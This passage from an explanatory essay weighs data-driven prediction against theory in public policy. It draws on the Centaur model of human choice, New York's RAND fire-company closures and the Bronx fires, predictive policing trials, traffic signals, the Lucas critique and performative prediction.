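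A small number of pools may account for much of the gap between 2.62 and 6.42. In three of the 44, only the probabilities varied, not the prizes, so a random forest trained on one of them could not learn how people value different amounts. Andrews and colleagues estimate that the forest's error was about 5.5 times prospect theory's when it learned from one of these three pools, and about 1.4 times when it learned from any other pool. The three were used for training in 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or nearly 7 percent, which is enough to affect the 95th percentile.

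More varied training data also helped the machine-learning methods, and the gap narrowed when the researchers trained each method on three pools instead of one. This is the strongest argument for purely predictive methods, because a company with data on thousands of kinds of gamble might rarely meet a new one. A theory is more valuable when the data are narrow or when someone wants to try a policy for the first time. Consistent with this, Liang cites research on payments to poor families in which economic models recommended better policies for new places than purely predictive methods did. She adds that economists still need more evidence on how widely such results apply.

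### Ten million choices

Centaur is the largest attempt so far to train a predictive model on sufficiently varied data. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) built it by further training a language model from Meta on 160 psychology experiments, each written out in ordinary English. The experiments contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people.

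In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological theories did. This is the easier kind of test, since the new people were doing familiar tasks. Centaur still predicted better than the theories when the researchers gave one experiment a new story and added a third option to another. It also improved on the language model it was built from in a test of logical reasoning, a type of task missing from its additional training.

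These results weaken the case that predictions hold in new situations only if they come from a theory. A random forest is trained from scratch on each task, while Centaur is built on a language model already trained on a vast amount of writing by and about people. That writing includes psychology and economics, so Centaur isn't free of theory, even though nobody built a particular theory into it.

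How far Centaur's success will extend is less clear. Wei Liu and Nai Ding later removed or contradicted the instructions in some of the tasks, and Centaur often still predicted the choices of people who had read the original ones. Someone who understood the task would have changed their answer. Centaur may partly have learned which answers people tend to give in experiments that look a certain way, in which case its predictions would fail when an experiment looked familiar but the task was different.

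## What happens when a city acts on the predictions?

When a city uses predictions to place fire engines or send out patrols, it may change how many fires or burglaries happen, or how many of them officials record, whereas predicting what someone will choose in an experiment doesn't change the choice. Bettencourt classed fire and crime as simple problems, with clear measures of success and time scales of minutes. New York had used data to plan its fire service four decades before he wrote, and the Los Angeles police had recently tried something similar with burglary.

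### How New York chose which fire companies to close

Between 1963 and 1968, yearly fire alarms in New York rose from 116,000 to 227,000, while the fire department hardly grew. In 1968 the city and RAND, a research organisation known for military work, set up the New York City-RAND Institute. Green and Kolesar (2004) describe its work in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, and Kolesar was on the team. The researchers rode to fires with the crews, spent months cleaning up the department's punch cards and built a computer simulation of its operations.

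They judged policies mainly by response time, meaning how long an engine took to arrive. Nobody knew how fast fire engines travelled, so the team timed them, although some firefighters threw the stopwatches against the firehouse walls. To estimate distances, the team used a square-root law. In a simplified form,

average distance ≈ k × √(A / (n − b))

where A is a district's area, n is the number of fire companies stationed there, b is the average number already busy and k is a constant. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) reports that the city based some of its changes on a model of this kind.

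Suppose two districts are the same size, but one has 16 fire companies and the other has 4. If none are busy, closing a company adds about 3 percent to the average distance companies travel to a fire in the first district and 15 percent in the second. Judged by average response time, closing a company does less harm in the first district. But if the first district has more than about nine times as many fires as the second, closing a company there adds more to the total distance traveled to all fires. If half of its 16 companies are usually busy, that threshold falls to about 3.2 times as many fires.

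According to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975), the city disbanded six of its 375 companies in November 1972 and moved seven others. More closures followed as the city ran out of money. Green and Kolesar count 24 closed locations by 1978, with 10 of those companies permanently disbanded. They say a later model, which calculated response times for every alarm box from past alarms, played a central part in these decisions, alongside politics. The union and some neighbourhoods sued, and the analysis helped the city win.

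Thomson (2012) explains in the magazine *Fire Engineering* why such a method tends to take companies from the places with the most fires. The modellers looked for areas with "favorable response times", where the city could close a company and still respond as quickly as in other areas with the same hazard. But response times were often short because the city had put extra companies where there were many fires. Thomson found the same pattern in closures decades later. Of 26 that the city made in 2003 or planned in 2011, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

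The choice of target also depended on the modellers' presumption, quoted by Thomson, that faster responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". *RAND's Fire Severity and Response Distance (1977)* later examined 115,000 fires from 1968 to 1970. The share that had become serious typically rose about 5 percent for each extra mile the first company travelled. That supports the presumption, but the data came from before the closures, when a distant company could more often count on help from others nearby.

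### What burned the Bronx?

The Bronx lost about 100,000 homes, roughly one in five, to arson and abandonment between 1970 and 1981, according to *The Burning of the Bronx* (2026), a Metropolitics review of a book by the historian Bench Ansfield.

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace blame the closures for much of this. In *Urban Fire as an Unstabilized Parasite* (1983), they argue that the cuts started an epidemic of fire that spread from one area to another. This is plausible, because a fire that burns longer can damage neighbouring buildings, which may burn later if they are left empty. The journalist Joe Flood made a similar case in *The Fires*. Its publisher, Penguin Random House, says fires displaced more than 600,000 people "all thanks to" the withdrawal of fire protection.

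The modellers replied in 1980 with *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, which accuses the Wallaces of repeating old allegations. One allegation was that the modellers had checked their formulas only against their own simulation. Green and Kolesar say that other cities have since confirmed the travel-time model. That addresses doubts about how fast engines travel, but not about the effects of arriving late.

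Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, apparently a relative of the fire chief, John O'Hagan, gives the most detailed defence of the fire department in her piece *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*. She counts ten companies opened and five disbanded in the Bronx from 1965 to 1977, but many of the openings came before the cuts, and alarms rose much faster than the number of companies. She also notes that fire deaths in the city fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975, which is evidence against a general collapse of the service, although the Bronx was losing residents at the time.

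Her figures for building fires don't settle the matter either. The Bronx had 10,937 in 1969, 13,996 in 1976 and 10,054 in 1978. The Wallaces would expect the 28 percent rise after the first closures. The quick fall afterwards is harder for them to explain, unless many of the most vulnerable buildings had already gone.

Ansfield blames landlords. In 1968 Congress authorised FAIR plans, which insured buildings that private insurers would not cover, sometimes for far more than their market value. Metropolitics describes a landlord who bought a Bronx building for $5,000, insured it for about 50 times as much and hired a handyman to burn it down. Public housing, where nobody could collect such a payout, largely escaped the fires, but the comparison is imperfect because public housing was also often built of concrete. Ansfield adds that thousands of homes the city had seized for unpaid taxes escaped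 too. However, the city took them over only in the late 1970s, when fires were already declining.

Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *The Bronx Is Burning*, tested the insurance explanation in 26 cities. They compared neighbourhoods that had been losing private insurers with other neighbourhoods, before and after 1968, in states with and without FAIR plans. Because of the plans, each affected census tract lost an average of 313 homes built before 1940, about 30 percent of its 1950 housing. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* cites a related estimate of 13,000 extra fires in New York State in one year.

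This is good evidence that insurance was a major cause of the housing loss. But alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, so neither the FAIR plans nor the closures can have started the rise. The closures may still have made the fires more destructive, but an average across 26 cities can't show by how much.

In a 2018 University of Chicago podcast, Bettencourt called the fire department's work the most famous example of cities using data destructively. He recalled planners reasoning that a fire costs less where property is cheap, but Green and Kolesar describe a method based on response times. A crew can treat a burning building as a simple problem, but the effect of the city's decision on housing would have taken years to see, even if officials had been measuring it.

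### Burglaries as aftershocks

In 2014, Bettencourt saw no reason in principle why patrols could not control crime by similar methods, and cited work in Los Angeles. Researchers there had adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Burglars often return to a house or street they have already robbed, so one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. For a square 150 metres across, the model estimates the rate of crime at time t as

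λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the usual rate, the sum covers each past crime at time tᵢ, θ is the average number of further crimes that each one sets off, and ω is how fast that effect fades. Suppose μ is 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. One day after a burglary, the rate is about 0.028, nearly three times the usual figure. After a month it is almost back to normal.

An early version of the program, using old records, predicted the time and place of 25 percent of a day's burglaries in part of Los Angeles, according to a *New Scientist* report quoted in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Field Experiments from other disciplines*. Mohler, Short and colleagues then tested the program on real patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions (*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, 2015). Each day they chose at random whether officers received a map from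 the program or one from the department's crime analysts. The officers didn't know which they had.

In Los Angeles and in Kent, England, the squares the program picked contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the squares the analysts picked. In Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4 percent for every 1,000 minutes officers spent in the program's squares. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* reports 4.3 fewer crimes a week at average patrol levels, which implies a starting level of about 58 crimes a week.

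The evidence that the program improved forecasts is stronger than the evidence that it reduced crime. The researchers randomised which map officers used, but not how long they spent in the marked squares. Officers may have had more time for the squares on quiet days, which would make patrols look effective even if they did nothing. Patrols using the analysts' maps had no statistically significant effect, which makes that explanation less likely, but they were also associated with an estimated reduction in crime, about half as large. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, presents the 7.4 percent as a gain over the analysts' patrols. That overstates the result, because a significant effect for one map and not the other doesn't establish a difference between them. Mohler and another of the researchers co-founded PredPol, the company that sold the program.

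In a later trial in Philadelphia, police sent marked cars to squares where crime was predicted. Property crime there was 31 percent lower than expected, but such small areas had so few crimes that chance could explain the difference.

### When the police create the data

Crime forecasts usually rely on police records, and police record more crime in the places they patrol. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol's published method to drug offences in Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that drug use was similar across racial groups, but the program would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20 percent more offences in the map squares the program chose, the program rated its original choices as increasingly likely sites of crime.

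In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018) explained the process with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for a district. The police draw a ball, patrol that district and add another ball of its colour if they find a crime. Suppose the two districts have equal crime but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 blue. On average, patrols will add 60 red balls for every 40 blue, so the new records will not reveal the original mistake. If the red district has even slightly more crime, it will eventually receive nearly all the patrols.

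Ensign and colleagues also found a remedy, which gives less weight to crimes found in places police visit often. If patrols go to one district on 80 percent of days and another on 20 percent, a crime found in the second should count four times as much as one found in the first. To apply this, the police have to know how their patrols produce the records, but they don't need a theory of why people commit crimes.

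These results apply less to burglary, because most victims report it whether or not a patrol is nearby. PredPol said it did not use its program to predict drug crime. In the Los Angeles trial, officers made more arrests in the program's squares, but not after adjusting for the higher crime there. Victim reports don't remove the problem entirely, because some people avoid calling the police and patrols still add the crimes they find to the data.

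The Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general said in 2019 that inconsistent data made it impossible to tell whether the program worked. The department dropped it in April 2020, citing its cost. Santa Cruz, which had hosted the first field test, banned predictive policing the same year.

In 2023, the news site The Markup checked 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100, or less than half a percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. A burglary in one small square during one shift is so rare that even an excellent forecast would usually be wrong, so a fairer test would compare the program with a map of last year's burglaries. Still, an officer who followed more than 200 predictions for each match would have good reason to ignore them.

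### Traffic lights and ambulances

Adaptive traffic signals have a much better record. Detectors count approaching vehicles, and a program adjusts the lights within seconds. In a 2012 trial at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, a system called Surtrac cut travel times by about a quarter and waiting times by about 40 percent, according to its developers. London has used an older system, SCOOT, since the 1980s, and its transport authority reports that it cuts delays by about 12 percent. By contrast, British researchers estimated in 1986 that a fixed signal timetable gets about 3 percent worse each year as traffic changes.

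Faster journeys may also attract more traffic. The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner (2011) found that driving in US cities rises almost in proportion to the length of major highways, so new roads bring little lasting relief from congestion. Better signals add capacity to existing roads and could have a similar effect, which a trial lasting a few weeks would not show.

Singapore deals with this by using road tolls as a second control. It reviews the tolls every three months, raising them where traffic falls below a target speed and lowering them where traffic is faster than necessary. Officials don't have to predict how many extra drivers a faster road will attract, because they can adjust the tolls after the drivers appear.

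Predictions can also stay accurate when the thing predicted doesn't react to the policy. Green and Kolesar describe a 1969 simulation of ambulances in Brooklyn, which showed that stationing them near patients, instead of at hospitals, would save more time. New York began parking ambulances at the kerb, and was still doing so 35 years later. Moving an ambulance doesn't change where people fall ill, so old records remained a fair guide to where ambulances would be needed.

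### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described the general form of this problem in 1976. He argued that a pattern found under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy.

His argument is easiest to follow with inflation. Suppose that

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in percent. For years inflation has averaged 2 percent, and people expect 2. Whenever it happens to reach 4, firms mistake higher prices for higher demand and hire more workers, and unemployment falls to 3. An analyst who has only the records sees that each extra point of inflation goes with one point less unemployment. The government therefore aims for 4 percent every year. Once people expect 4, unemployment returns to 5, and the country is left with higher inflation.

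The pattern in the records was real, and a longer record from the same years would only have made the analyst more confident. Foreseeing the failure required knowing that expectations mattered. Lucas concluded that economists should model people's aims and constraints, which he thought would change less than their behaviour.

New York's fire department had run into a mechanical version of the problem. Wolfe describes how the department added a second company, Engine 85, to the overworked Engine 82's firehouse in 1967, expecting to halve the first company's workload. The next year they were the two busiest engines in the city. Alarms had increased, but dispatchers also had a rule to send three engines to each alarm if they were available. In busy periods they had often been sending only one, so the new engine mostly joined responses that would have gone ahead without it. The RAND team found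 this by using a simulation that included the dispatch rule, and could not have found it from past workloads alone.

Lucas's critique shows only that a pattern can break. In 1995, Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the research citing it and found almost no evidence that it had mattered in practice. Many policy changes are small, and people may barely notice them. A model of people's aims can also be wrong, and may then predict the effects of a new policy less accurately than the old pattern would.

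### When refitting settles down

A city could respond to Lucas's critique by refitting its model whenever behaviour changes. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. The title is their term for predictions that affect what they predict.

Suppose a district would have 10 burglaries a week without patrols, and each predicted burglary brings enough patrols to prevent half of one. If the forecast is F, the number of burglaries will be

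10 − 0.5 × F

A forecast of 10 leads to 5 burglaries. Refitting gives a forecast of 5, which leads to 7.5 burglaries, and a forecast of 7.5 then leads to 6.25. The forecasts settle at about 6.7, where the forecast and the result agree. If each predicted burglary prevented 1.2 burglaries instead, a forecast of 5 would be followed by forecasts of 4, 5.2, 3.8 and 5.5, and the swings would grow each time.

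Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Let ε measure how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. Let γ measure how sharply the model's expected error rises as it moves away from the best fit, and β how strongly a change in the data alters the direction of the next adjustment. Under certain conditions on the error measure, repeated refitting settles down if

ε < γ/β

In the burglary example, γ and β are equal, so the forecasts settle when each predicted burglary changes the result by less than one.

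A stable forecast can still be misleading. Suppose residents report 10 drug offences a week, and patrols record one more offence for every two the program predicts. The forecasts will rise to 20 and stop there. They will then match the records perfectly, though half of those records exist only because patrols followed the forecasts. Comparing the forecasts with the records would not reveal this, but an independent survey of drug use might.

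### When can a trial replace a theory?

A randomised trial avoids Lucas's problem by changing the policy and measuring what people do. A city can often rely on a trial instead of a theory if it can try the policy in many similar places or on many days, see the results soon, and prevent one group's treatment from affecting another. It also has to apply the policy later under similar conditions, because the results may not hold for new groups.

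A city can meet these requirements when testing traffic signal timing, because it can switch between two systems on random days and compare delays by the end of the month. The Los Angeles trial met them for burglary over several months. It could not show whether burglars would learn to avoid the predicted squares over several years, or whether residents would come to trust the police less.

Effects that spread between groups are a problem for trials, but researchers can sometimes measure them. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) studied a French programme that helped young graduates find work. In each of 235 areas, they randomly set the share of job seekers offered help, from none to all. The people who received help found jobs sooner, but partly by taking jobs that others would have had. An ordinary trial that compared job seekers in the same area would have counted those lost jobs as part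 of the programme's success.

New York could hardly have tested its fire company closures this way. It had only a few companies to close, fires could spread beyond the district that lost one, and the damage to housing took years to appear. Before closing any companies, the city needed an explanation of why buildings were burning, and by 1972 that explanation would have had to include the insurance money landlords could collect.
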